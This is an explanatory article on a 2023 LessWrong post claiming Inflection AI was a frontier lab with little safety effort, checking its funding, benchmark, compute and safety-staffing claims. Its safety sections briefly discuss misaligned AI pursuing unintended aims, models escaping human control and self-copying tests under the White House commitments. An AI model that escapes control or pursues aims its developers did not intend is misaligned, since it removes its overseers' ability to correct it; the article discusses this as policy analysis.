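# "Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab": the 2023 LessWrong post and what became of its warning

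## What the post claimed about Inflection in August 2023

Inflection AI is an American artificial intelligence company that Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded in 2022. Suleyman, its first chief executive, had co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Simonyan had been a researcher at DeepMind, and Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn. The company began inside the venture capital firm Greylock, on whose website Suleyman described Inflection as "an AI-first consumer products company". On 9 August 2023, Nikola Jurkovic argued in *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* that it was also one of the handful of developers building the most powerful AI systems in the world. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members often write about the dangers of advanced AI.

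Little about Inflection's product suggested this. The company launched its chatbot Pi, short for "personal intelligence", in early May 2023. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, found it jarring to hear Suleyman emphasize Pi's limits while most start-ups were advertising how much their software could do. Suleyman wanted Pi to listen and converse well. Unlike ChatGPT and Google's Bard, it did not write research reports or code.

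Pi ran on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. Finishing a run within months takes a cluster, a large group of specialised chips linked together to train one model. Frontier labs are developers that train models at or near the most capable level of their time. In the summer of 2023, the most capable model was OpenAI's GPT-4.

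Inflection announced its model, Inflection-1, on 22 June 2023. A week later it announced $1.3 billion in new funding from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Hoffman. Shin and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn* that the company planned to spend the money on a supercomputer. Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave would help build it with 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's most powerful AI chip.

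Jurkovic drew these facts together six weeks later in a short, mostly bulleted post. It argued that people should see Inflection as a frontier LLM lab "of similar magnitude" to Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that Inflection seemed to put less effort into safety than they did. Under five headings, the post claimed that Inflection had a lot of compute (computing power), had a lot of funding, had cutting-edge models, planned to train frontier models, and did not seem to acknowledge existential risks or have a sizable safety team. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An appendix supported the compute claim with rough calculations, which readers soon corrected.

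Eight days after the post appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz linked to it in *AI #25*, an issue of his widely read weekly newsletter, and introduced Inflection as the latest AI lab whose chief executive was calling for regulation.

### "AGI lab" and "frontier lab"

Jurkovic used "AGI lab" in the title and "frontier LLM lab" in the body, which are different claims. An AGI lab is a company trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. "Frontier lab" describes a company's position relative to competitors. A company with one of the largest clusters in the world may hold that position for ordinary commercial reasons, such as wanting to build a better companion app, and even a dozen researchers with no cluster may be aiming at AGI.

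Nearly all of the post's evidence, such as Inflection's chips, money, benchmark results and plans for larger models, shows how close the company was to the front of AI development. Readers can infer little from it about what the company intended to do there.

Suleyman rejected the AGI label in a September 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. "We're not an AGI company; we're not trying to build a superintelligence," he said. Inflection was building a personal AI, he explained, and was not working on either of the two capabilities he thought should give people pause: autonomy, where systems set their own goals and act without human oversight, and recursive self-improvement, where a system rewrites its own code or retrains itself.

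That disclaimer counts against the post's title but not its body. It described Inflection's products and research priorities, while the model behind Pi was general. Inflection tested the model on school and professional exams, mathematics and programming, and said its programming results were weak because its products did not need the skill. A company in that position can change its product plans far faster than a newcomer can assemble 22,000 H100s. The frontier claim therefore matters more than the stated aim to someone asking who might next train a model beyond GPT-4, though "AGI lab" was misleading for anyone asking who was trying to build autonomous agents.

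The looser label could also easily apply to other companies. One commenter had been thinking "roughly similar things" about Adept, a start-up building AI that operates other software, reasoning that its different approach still relied on scale.

### Funding

Jurkovic compared Inflection with the two rivals that had published valuations of their own.

| Company | Valuation | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
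| Inflection | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic (May 2023) | $4.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI (April 2023) | $28 billion | $11 billion |

The Inflection figures match what The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time of the June round. Inflection and Anthropic were level on these numbers. OpenAI was about seven times larger on both measures, which Jurkovic described as "within an order of magnitude" (a factor of ten). That is accurate, but it is a generous standard for "similar magnitude". The comparison omits DeepMind and Meta's AI group. Both were parts of very rich companies that could pay for training runs out of general revenue, so they had no obvious equivalent to a start-up's fundraising total.

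Funding is good evidence that a company can attempt frontier training, because chips are the main expense. Inflection had raised $225 million in early 2022, and it planned to build its cluster of 22,000 H100s with the far larger sum it raised in 2023. The funding and the cluster are therefore not fully independent evidence that Inflection was large.

But Inflection had only about 40 employees, while OpenAI and DeepMind each had hundreds. Jurkovic took the figure of 40 from LinkedIn, and Suleyman confirmed it to 80,000 Hours. It appears only in the post's discussion of safety staff, but it is also relevant to Inflection's size, because a company needs people as well as compute to build good models.

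### The models

Under a heading that placed Inflection "on the cutting edge of LLMs", Jurkovic wrote that Inflection-1 had benchmark results similar to those of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Jurkovic also wrote that Inflection seemed to be training a model about as capable as GPT-4, and expected the company to finish it by the end of 2023.

The parity with GPT-3.5 is easy to check. Inflection's technical memo, *Inflection-1* (2023), reports results on more than a dozen tests and gives a GPT-3.5 score for five of them.

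| Test (scores in per cent) | Inflection-1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 72.7 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | 62.9 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how an everyday passage continues | 85.8 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande: working out what a pronoun refers to | 83.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| HumanEval: writing short programs | 35.4 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

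Inflection-1 came out slightly ahead on four tests and well behind on programming, so "similar" is fair. "Cutting edge" is harder to defend. On both MMLU and GSM8K, Inflection-1 scored only about a sixth of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, three months before the memo. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because Inflection tested its model before the fine-tuning that often raises scores, and OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training data. Neither difference comes close to explaining a 29-point gap in school mathematics. Inflection itself ranked the model behind GPT-4 and the largest version of Google's PaLM 2.

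This was still a strong result for a company little more than a year old. Inflection-1 beat Meta's LLaMA on every test in the memo where both had a score, and Meta was on Jurkovic's list of major labs. A reader who counted Meta as a frontier developer because of its published models had reason to count Inflection too.

The expectation of a GPT-4-level model had weaker support. In its June announcement of *Inflection-1* (2023), the company promised another memo on one of its models "in the same compute class as PaLM-2 and GPT-4". Inflection sorted all models into only two compute classes, based on the FLOP used to train them. The lower class included everything up to PaLM-540B, an earlier Google model trained with roughly ten times the FLOP of GPT-3, and the upper class included everything above it. A model trained with slightly more FLOP than PaLM-540B would therefore have been in the same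 class as GPT-4 while using far less compute, and it could have been far less capable.

Suleyman gave firmer support in September, when he told 80,000 Hours that Pi ran on one of the company's smaller models and that Inflection was training models bigger than GPT-4. But a larger training run does not guarantee a better model, so Jurkovic's forecast depended on Inflection matching OpenAI's skill as well as its compute.

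### The plan for models 100 times larger

The most striking evidence in the post was a remark by Suleyman that "we" would train models ten times and then 100 times larger than GPT-4 within 18 months. Jurkovic cautioned that "it is unclear if 'we' refers to Inflection or humanity". If Suleyman meant the company, Inflection intended to overtake every rival, but if he meant the whole industry, the remark was only a forecast about AI in general.

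Other statements by Suleyman largely settle that the plan was Inflection's own. On 29 June 2023, in a livestream from the Collision technology conference, he said that the new supercomputer would "allow us to train models" at least ten times the size of GPT-4, as Shin and Kahn reported. The machine was Inflection's, so "us" almost certainly meant the company. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman first said that "we" would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, which in context meant the field. In his next sentence he repeated the hundredfold figure, saying that "even at Inflection" models would be 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. Jurkovic was right to hesitate, since Suleyman used "we" in both senses, but the 18-month plan was the company's. When Wiblin later asked about an Inflection training run 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4's, Suleyman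 defended it as safe and did not dispute its size.

"Larger" probably refers here to total training FLOP, the measure Suleyman used in the interview to compare successive GPT models, though people often use the word for a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. A hundredfold increase in FLOP takes chips and time, so anyone who knows the size of the cluster can check whether the claim is feasible.

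### Doubts about Suleyman's word

The main objection in the comments came from a user called Person, who thought Suleyman "an incredibly unreliable source of actual information" and attributed this to a marketing background. Person wrote that Suleyman made big predictions and drummed up hype in interviews, citing a recent forecast that developers would largely eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence, by 2025. Person also found the Inflection-1 memo very short compared with the reports on GPT-4 and PaLM 2, with little in it except condensed benchmark results. Person granted that Inflection "definitely has the compute" but thought there was probably too much "smoke" for it to rank with OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta in its effect on the market or on the arrival of AGI.

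Parts of this were poorly founded. Suleyman had worked on a youth helpline, human rights policy for the Mayor of London, applied AI at DeepMind, and product and policy at Google. None of these jobs was in marketing. Person had also cited a supposed exaggeration about compute as proof of unreliability, then withdrew that claim after a reply showed that Person had misread the post's calculation. Person kept the conclusion but called it an intuition.

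The complaint about the memo was accurate, since Inflection gave no details of the model's architecture, data or training procedure. But this omission is weaker evidence than Person suggested, because OpenAI's much longer GPT-4 report had also withheld those details.

Better evidence for Person's suspicion came a month later. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection's published memo showed its model beating Anthropic's Claude 1, among others, on most public benchmarks, but the memo contains no results for Claude. In the same interview, however, he said how many H100s were running and how many would be by December, and he urged other labs to be as open. Someone intent on hype would have had reason to avoid giving figures that outsiders could later check.

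Even if Person was right about Suleyman, this would not weaken all of the post's claims equally. The two most affected are the plan for models 100 times larger than GPT-4, which had no support beyond Suleyman's word, and the expectation of a GPT-4-level model by the end of the year, which depended on the company's hints about unreleased work. The claim about funding is barely affected, because Inflection had the money even if investors had believed a salesman. The same is true of the claim about chips, which Person conceded.

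## Estimating how much computing power Inflection had

Inflection was still assembling its 22,000 H100s when Jurkovic wrote, so the appendix to *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* estimated the speed of the smaller cluster the company was already using. Jurkovic made one estimate from the number of chips, one from the time Inflection would need to train GPT-4, and one from a benchmark result. These gave 3.6 × 10¹⁹, 6.7 × 10¹⁷ and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), respectively. The highest is more than 50 times the lowest. Jurkovic offered them as rough calculations "centered around 4e18" (4 × 10¹⁸).

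### Counting the chips

Jurkovic multiplied about 3,600 H100s by 10,000 teraFLOPS each. One teraFLOPS is a trillion (1e12) operations per second, so each chip would perform 1e16 operations per second and the cluster 3.6e19. The post mistakenly gives the speed of a single chip as 1e12 FLOPS, which is 10,000 times too small, but its total uses the correct conversion.

The number of chips was about right. Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) reported on 27 June that the cluster had "over 3,500" H100s, and Nvidia gave the exact number as 3,584.

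The estimated speed per chip was about ten times too high. Stephen McAleese commented that an H100 reaches 1,000 teraFLOPS or less, and Nvidia's specifications confirm this. For the SXM version, which most large training clusters use, Nvidia lists 1,979 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training language models, and 3,958 in 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's nominal speed by skipping values that are zero. Ordinary training cannot use sparsity, so the relevant peak is half of 1,979, or about 989 teraFLOPS.

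Inflection had published a figure on the same basis six weeks before the post. It expected its 22,000 chips to deliver 22 exaFLOPS (22 million teraFLOPS) in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,000 teraFLOPS per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs* gave 43.5 exaFLOPS for the same machine because it included the sparsity bonus.

With the correct chip speed, the existing cluster had a peak of about 3.5e18 FLOP/s. Real training runs are slower because chips wait part of the time for data from memory or from one another, and sometimes repeat calculations to save memory. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. At 40 per cent, a common planning figure, Inflection's cluster would do about 1.4e18 FLOP/s of useful work.

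### Working backwards from GPT-4

Epoch, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1e25 FLOP to train GPT-4. Jurkovic wrote that Inflection expected to be able to do the same in four months once it had tripled its cluster, and inferred that the existing cluster would need a year. Dividing 2.1e25 by the number of seconds in a year gives 6.7e17 FLOP/s for the existing cluster.

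Another commenter, Mo Putera, noticed that Epoch's estimate assumed 40 per cent utilisation, and divided by 0.4 to get 1.7e18. The original 6.7e17 was the speed of useful work, and 1.7e18 is the peak speed a cluster would need to sustain it. The chip count also gives a peak speed, so 1.7e18 is the right figure to compare with it. That is only half of what 3,584 H100s could do.

The premise that Inflection was tripling its cluster is a bigger problem. Going from 3,584 chips to 22,000 is a sixfold expansion, as Tom's Hardware also noted. Neither of Inflection's June announcements about the cluster mentions tripling it or says how long GPT-4 would take to train. The "three" probably comes from Suleyman's remark that 22,000 H100s were "three times more compute than what was used to train all of GPT-4". That compares Inflection's future cluster with OpenAI's resources, so it can't be used to estimate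 the cluster Inflection already had.

Replacing three with six makes the estimate worse. If 22,000 chips needed four months, 3,584 would need about two years, which implies a peak of roughly 8e17 FLOP/s, less than a quarter of the true figure. The four months must also be wrong, because 22,000 H100s would take that long only at about 9 per cent utilisation. Since both numbers are wrong, it is better to drop this method than to correct it.

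### The 11-minute benchmark

The remaining estimate was based on MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests that the industry consortium MLCommons runs. Inflection AI had announced that its cluster completed the "reference training task" for large language models in 11 minutes. Jurkovic described this as training GPT-3 to a log perplexity of 2.69, and admitted being unsure what that meant.

Log perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. A score of 2.69 is equivalent to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens. Scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, and Jurkovic could not find a modern model's score on the right dataset. He therefore assumed that Inflection could train GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019, in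 11 minutes. Dividing Epoch's estimate of GPT-2's training compute by that time gave 2.3e18 FLOP/s.

The 11-minute test covers about 0.4 per cent of a full GPT-3 training run, which would take about 45 hours at the same pace. Anyone who believed that Inflection could train all of GPT-3 in 11 minutes would overestimate the cluster's speed more than a hundredfold. Kanter (2023), in *MLPerf*, explains that participants start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a 175-billion-parameter model that has already trained on 12.5 billion tokens. They train it on about 1.3 billion more, until it reaches the target score. One reader objected that the test covers only 0.4 per cent of C4, the collection of web text it draws on, but C4 contains about 174 billion tokens, so the test uses roughly 0.7 per cent of it.

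The token count allows a direct calculation without GPT-2. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

6 × 175 billion parameters × 1.3 billion tokens ≈ 1.4e21 FLOP

Nvidia reported a time of 10.9 minutes, or 654 seconds, which gives 2.1e18 FLOP/s. Salvator's *Acing the Test* puts the benchmark at one billion tokens, which would lower the result to 1.6e18. Jurkovic's estimate of 2.3e18 was close to both because training GPT-2 happened to take about as many operations as the short part of GPT-3's training used in the benchmark.

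This is the only one of the three methods that uses a measurement of Inflection's cluster at work. The cluster achieved the equivalent of 45 to 59 per cent of its 16-bit peak, above the assumed 40 per cent. Part of the difference arose because Nvidia and CoreWeave tuned their software for the benchmark and ran parts of the calculation in faster 8-bit arithmetic. The 11-minute test was also too short to reveal much about the hardware failures that interrupt runs lasting months. For a long run, 40 per cent remains a reasonable assumption.

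### Why the post's central figure was nearly right

| Method | Post's estimate (FLOP/s) | Useful speed after correction (FLOP/s) | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 3.6e19 | 1.4e18 | Chip speed ten times too high |
| Time to train GPT-4 | 6.7e17 | 3.3e17 to 6.7e17 | Unsupported premises about tripling and four months |
| MLPerf benchmark | 2.3e18 | 1.6e18 to 2.1e18 | Wrong model, with a similar FLOP total by chance |

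The post's central value of 4e18 is the geometric mean of its three estimates. Their product is about 5.5e55, and the cube root of that is 3.8e18. A geometric mean suits estimates that differ by large factors. An ordinary average would have been 1.3e19, pulled up by the highest estimate.

The cluster's real peak was 3.5e18, so Jurkovic came within about 10 per cent of it. Much of this was luck, because the errors in the three estimates nearly cancelled in the geometric mean. The chip count gave ten times the true peak, the GPT-4 method about a fifth of it, and the benchmark about two thirds. If Jurkovic had corrected only the chip speed, the mean would have fallen to 1.8e18, half the real peak. Jurkovic never specified whether 4e18 was a peak or a useful speed. As an estimate of useful speed, it was nearly three times too high.

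### From a cluster's speed to a training run

A commenter named Cervera objected to Suleyman's "three times more compute" for a different reason, comparing it to confusing watts, the rate at which a device uses energy, with watt-hours, the total it has used. A cluster's speed is measured in FLOP/s, but the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, which also depends on how long the cluster runs. Cervera took Suleyman to mean that Inflection's planned cluster would be three times as fast as the one OpenAI used. Such a cluster could train GPT-4 in a third of the time, or in the same time using a third of its chips.

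Outside estimates fit that reading. Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a survey of the chip market that draws partly on anonymous industry contacts, reported that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 10,000 to 25,000 A100s, Nvidia's previous top AI chip. An H100 trains models about 2.3 times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. By that measure, 22,000 H100s equal about 51,000 A100s, two to five times the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-4 cluster.

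Dividing Epoch's total for GPT-4 by each cluster's useful speed gives the length of a comparable run.

| Cluster | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Useful speed at 40% (FLOP/s) | Time for 2.1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 H100s | 3.5e18 | 1.4e18 | about 170 days |
| 22,000 H100s | 2.2e19 | 8.7e18 | about 28 days |

The least certain number here is 2.1e25, Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI has not published a figure, and when Inflection compared a later model's training compute with GPT-4's, Willison (2024) remarked that he had not known GPT-4's was public. If Epoch's estimate is too high or too low, the times calculated from it change in proportion.

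Utilisation could also fall as a cluster grows, since more chips have to exchange data, but the benchmark results suggest that the loss would be modest. Nvidia retained 89 per cent of its efficiency when it went from 768 H100s to 3,584. Salvator later reported that 10,752 H100s, three times as many, finished the GPT-3 test in 3.9 minutes, which was about 2.8 times as fast.

The same method gives training times for the models Suleyman planned, which were ten and 100 times larger than GPT-4. The 22,000 H100s could complete the tenfold run in about nine months if Inflection used them for little else. A model 100 times larger would take more than seven years. Running every chip for the full 18 months that Suleyman allowed would reach only about 20 times GPT-4's training compute. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic might double that.

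The hundredfold plan therefore needed several times more chips than Inflection had announced, yet Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the company could do it "with the compute that we have". Later in the interview, while explaining why nobody would soon spend $10 billion on a single training run, he agreed that a three-year run was unlikely. Jurkovic's post treated his claim about compute as evidence of Inflection's ambitions. It may still have been, but it was not a credible plan for this cluster.

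### Whether the corrections weaken the post's argument

The corrections concern the existing cluster, which was never the strongest part of the case. By Pascal's conversion rate, 3,584 H100s were equivalent to about 8,000 A100s. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* reports that Meta had about 21,000 A100s at the time. Inflection could have trained a GPT-4-sized model, but it would have needed its whole cluster for nearly six months. The uncorrected chip count would have suggested 17 days, leading readers who relied on it to think Inflection already had the computing power of a leading lab.

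The argument depended mostly on the planned 22,000 chips, and Jurkovic's errors do not affect that number. A company able to repeat GPT-4's training run every month would clearly have had enough compute to belong on the post's list. In August 2023, it was still uncertain whether the chips would arrive. Cloud providers were running out of H100s, and Pascal estimated that a start-up ordering 5,000 might wait six months for the last of them. Inflection had an advantage because Nvidia decided which customers got chips first and had just invested in the company. Suleyman told Pascal that "way more than 3.5k" were already running and that all 22,000 would be by December. If he was right, the cluster already had more chips than the post had counted when readers were correcting that count.

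Inflection did not own all of this hardware. It called the machine in the benchmark "the Inflection AI cluster", but CoreWeave's *MLPerf Results* called it "a CoreWeave H100 Cloud Supercomputer", built for Inflection, which had donated computing time for the test. Nvidia also said the 3,584 chips were at CoreWeave, and credited Inflection with helping to develop the cluster. Companies like CoreWeave buy chips and rent them to start-ups, so Inflection almost certainly rented these. Tom's Hardware placed the same number of chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud instead. That looks like a mistake about this cluster, although Pascal lists Inflection as a customer of both providers. When Inflection announced the larger cluster, it named CoreWeave and Nvidia as partners in building it but did not say who would own the chips.

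A company can rent its chips and still be a frontier lab. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic used Amazon's and Google's. But rented chips are a less durable sign of a company's importance, because when the tenant leaves, the owner keeps the cluster and can rent it to someone else.

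## Judging Inflection's safety effort from public evidence

Outsiders could check Inflection's computing power because the company, its suppliers and an industry consortium had all published numbers. No such numbers existed for its safety work, so Jurkovic relied on indirect signs. The company's safety web page mentioned neither existential nor catastrophic risk. Two of its 19 job openings were on the safety team. LinkedIn listed about 40 employees, none of whom were listed as working on safety at Inflection. Jurkovic guessed that fewer than five people did such work, and presented the post's conclusions about safety as tentative.

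### Counting safety staff

The LinkedIn search is weak evidence, because many people describe their jobs vaguely on the site. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese ranked LinkedIn as less reliable than staff web pages, enquiries to employees and publication records. On 21 July 2023, 19 days before the post, Inflection also wrote in *The precautionary principle* that an "internal Safety team" continuously tested its models and worked with outside experts.

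Jurkovic's guess of fewer than five people could still have been right, but it could not show that Inflection put in less effort than its rivals, because the post gave no staffing figures for them. Four people out of 40 would have been a tenth of the company, and two of 19 openings is about the same share.

Figures for other labs suggest that a tenth was not low. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, put its size at about 20 people, in a company of several hundred. Others at OpenAI worked on more immediate kinds of safety, so the company's full share was higher. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and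 xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Olson called spending on safety roles a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, objects that Olson left "safety" undefined, although alignment research, content moderation and policy are different jobs. The 2026 count also does not establish what share of these companies' staff worked on safety in 2023.

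The share of staff working on safety is also the wrong measure for some purposes. It shows how a company divides its resources, but a small developer has to do as much work as a large one to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Four people would have been very few for a developer planning to train models larger than GPT-4, whatever the company's size. Jurkovic's concern is reasonable when judged by the number of safety staff, even though the evidence did not support the comparison with other labs.

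Job titles also don't always show who does safety work. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection shaped Pi's behaviour through heavy fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards responses people rate highly. The engineers who did this made Pi safer to use, but they may not have belonged to a safety team. Suleyman also acknowledged that Inflection, unlike OpenAI, did not build moderation tools for others, and said that it would add people for such projects once it had grown.

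Mowshowitz was harsher than Jurkovic. He thought Inflection was not hiring even the team it would need for "mundane safety", meaning ordinary product safety. But he was commenting on Jurkovic's evidence, so his verdict is not independent. Product safety was also where Inflection had the most to show. It did not let other businesses build on its model, which limited how people could misuse it. Suleyman overstated Pi's safety when he told 80,000 Hours that no jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) worked on it. Within two months, Inflection was running a bounty programme inviting security researchers to find such weaknesses.

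### Misuse and misalignment

Inflection's July statement about the White House is more informative about the company's views on extinction than its safety page, which was a non-technical account of how it set rules for Pi and monitored the chatbot's behaviour. In the statement, the company wrote that within a decade, without guardrails and technical advances, an AI "might quickly get better than us at every conceivable cognitive task". It called keeping such systems under "meaningful human control" the great challenge. Inflection thus acknowledged that humans could lose control of AI, though it didn't use the term "existential risk". The statement was already public when Jurkovic wrote.

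The statement did not explain how Inflection would meet the challenge. Its specific promises covered testing, a list of Pi's known limitations, sharing information with companies and governments, and keeping chatbots out of elections. Zach Stein-Perlman made this criticism four days after Jurkovic's post, in reply to Chris Leong's (2023) *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*, which asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum for evidence. He wrote that Inflection treated safety "in a prosaic manner" and did not really engage with misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. He judged Inflection much worse than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind at planning for this, and wrote that it "doesn't seem to have a safety plan or realize it needs one".

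Mowshowitz traced the problem to Suleyman's idea of the danger. In August 2023 Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that called for international rules on AI. Mowshowitz read it as an argument about proliferation, the spread of powerful systems to criminals, hostile states and lone attackers. He found no sign that Suleyman had considered that a misaligned system could be dangerous even in the hands of a careful developer. He also suspected Suleyman of self-interest, more than he did OpenAI or Anthropic. Rules against openly released models would protect a company that kept its own model private. Suleyman later conceded to 80,000 Hours that he had "a total conflict of interest" on this question, but still thought he was right.

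Mowshowitz postponed a final judgement until Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* came out in September. He had taken its central phrase, "the containment problem", as a hint that Suleyman was leaving out alignment. In an interview with Marketplace (2023), Suleyman defined containment more broadly, as the ability to slow or stop any technology at any point in its development or deployment. But that ability helps only if someone can tell when a system has become dangerous, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to work out.

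Suleyman gave his fullest answer in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said misuse was the near-term problem and models that escaped human control were perhaps a decade away. He put the chance of some kind of existential threat within that decade at "a nontrivial percentage". He thought the danger came from autonomy and recursive self-improvement, not from the size of a training run, and promised to step back from both when that became necessary. Wiblin objected that ten years was not long to solve a hard problem. Suleyman agreed, called misalignment "super critical" and said ten times more people should be working on it.

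About two weeks later Suleyman told *MIT Technology Review* that "the existential-risk stuff" had been "a completely bonkers distraction", as Fortune (2023) reported. He preferred to discuss privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. This can be reconciled with his earlier statements, because he had told Wiblin that his reluctance to discuss misalignment was tactical. He said that talk of superintelligence made policymakers stop listening, whereas talk of misuse persuaded them. But if he chose his public words for their effect, they are weak evidence of what he believed. Stein-Perlman had already noticed that Suleyman seemed to call AI risk both a big deal and not a big deal.

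Suleyman and his critics disagreed mainly about where dangerous behaviour would come from. Inflection's decision not to work on autonomy was a serious precaution if developers have to build autonomy in deliberately. But if dangerous abilities can emerge just from making a model larger, a company planning a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's needs safeguards during training, and Inflection had published none.

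### What the 2023 pledges required

Suleyman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it showed he was willing to endorse the concern in public, but did not oblige him or Inflection to do anything. He also called on Twitter for "Scale & Capabilities Audits" of the largest training runs, and told 80,000 Hours that the law should require audits of model size. Such a law would have constrained Inflection along with its rivals, but the proposal did not bind the company until a government passed one.

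The White House commitments of 21 July 2023, which Inflection signed with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, were more specific. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to bring in independent experts for major releases. They were to test whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself, which bears directly on loss of control. They also agreed to protect their models from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, publish safety reports, and support safety research.

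Most of this did not yet apply to Inflection. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than the current frontier, including GPT-4. Within days, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that a new model only as capable as GPT-4 would fall outside the commitments (CNAS, 2023). Inflection ranked its own model behind GPT-4, so it could have released Pi unchanged without any of the promised testing. The larger models it was planning would have been covered if they surpassed GPT-4. Even then, the agreement did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press observed in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), a report that PBS carried.

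The White House had therefore counted Inflection among the leading developers almost three weeks before Jurkovic argued that people should. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, later listed the same seven companies as having frontier models or working towards them. But the Associated Press named only four companies in its headline and left Inflection among the "other tech firms". When Leong asked about Suleyman, he introduced Inflection as a company "which some have suggested should be considered a major lab". The post was news mainly to people who study the risk of misalignment, and they were the readers most likely to question the company's plans. A place on the White House list did not prove frontier status, since the eight companies that joined in September included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which few people would call frontier labs.

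In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 30 yes-or-no questions to check for public evidence that each company had met the eight commitments. Two researchers scored every answer independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. The table gives the results for the first seven signatories.

| Company (scores in per cent) | Overall | Red-teaming | Protecting models from theft | Public reporting |
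|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 100 | 67 | 71 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Google | 77 | 67 | 33 | 86 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 33 | 67 | 71 |
| Amazon | 67 | 33 | 33 | 86 |
| Meta | 67 | 67 | 0 | 71 |
| Inflection | 37 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

Inflection met 11 of the 30 criteria, and four of those concerned watermarks and other marks of origin for audio and images. Many companies got full marks on those four only because they made no audio or image models. Inflection was also the only one of the seven that did not reply when *MIT Technology Review* asked about the commitments a year after the signing.

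These scores support Jurkovic's ranking, with two reservations. Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so a zero means they found no adequate public evidence, and the company may have done the work privately. They also collected evidence until the end of 2024 and judged each company's main model at that date. By then, most of the people who had built Pi had been at Microsoft for nine months. Inflection did better than OpenAI and Anthropic on one question, since only Inflection and Google showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

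### The policy for the UK summit

The evidence for that authority appears in a longer document, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), which Inflection published on 30 October. The British government had asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas, from model testing to data controls, before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Most companies published theirs on 27 October. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists Inflection's policy beside those of the other six White House signatories.

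According to the policy, Inflection's in-house safety team did not report to any product or technical team, and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Mental health professionals had tested how Pi handled sensitive conversations, and another project was investigating whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. The safety team also monitored suspicious activity around the clock. Inflection did not give the team's size, but keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes at least four full-time employees. Either the team had grown larger than Jurkovic guessed, or it relied heavily on automatic alerts and on-call staff.

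The policy was weakest on misalignment, the danger that most worried Jurkovic's readers, and did not treat it as a separate problem. Inflection promised to scale up its models in phases and check their safety at each step, but it named no result that would make it stop training. A model had to pass the safety team's tests before public launch, and the company's listed standards for those tests covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content. This fits Suleyman's view that a training run is not dangerous in itself.

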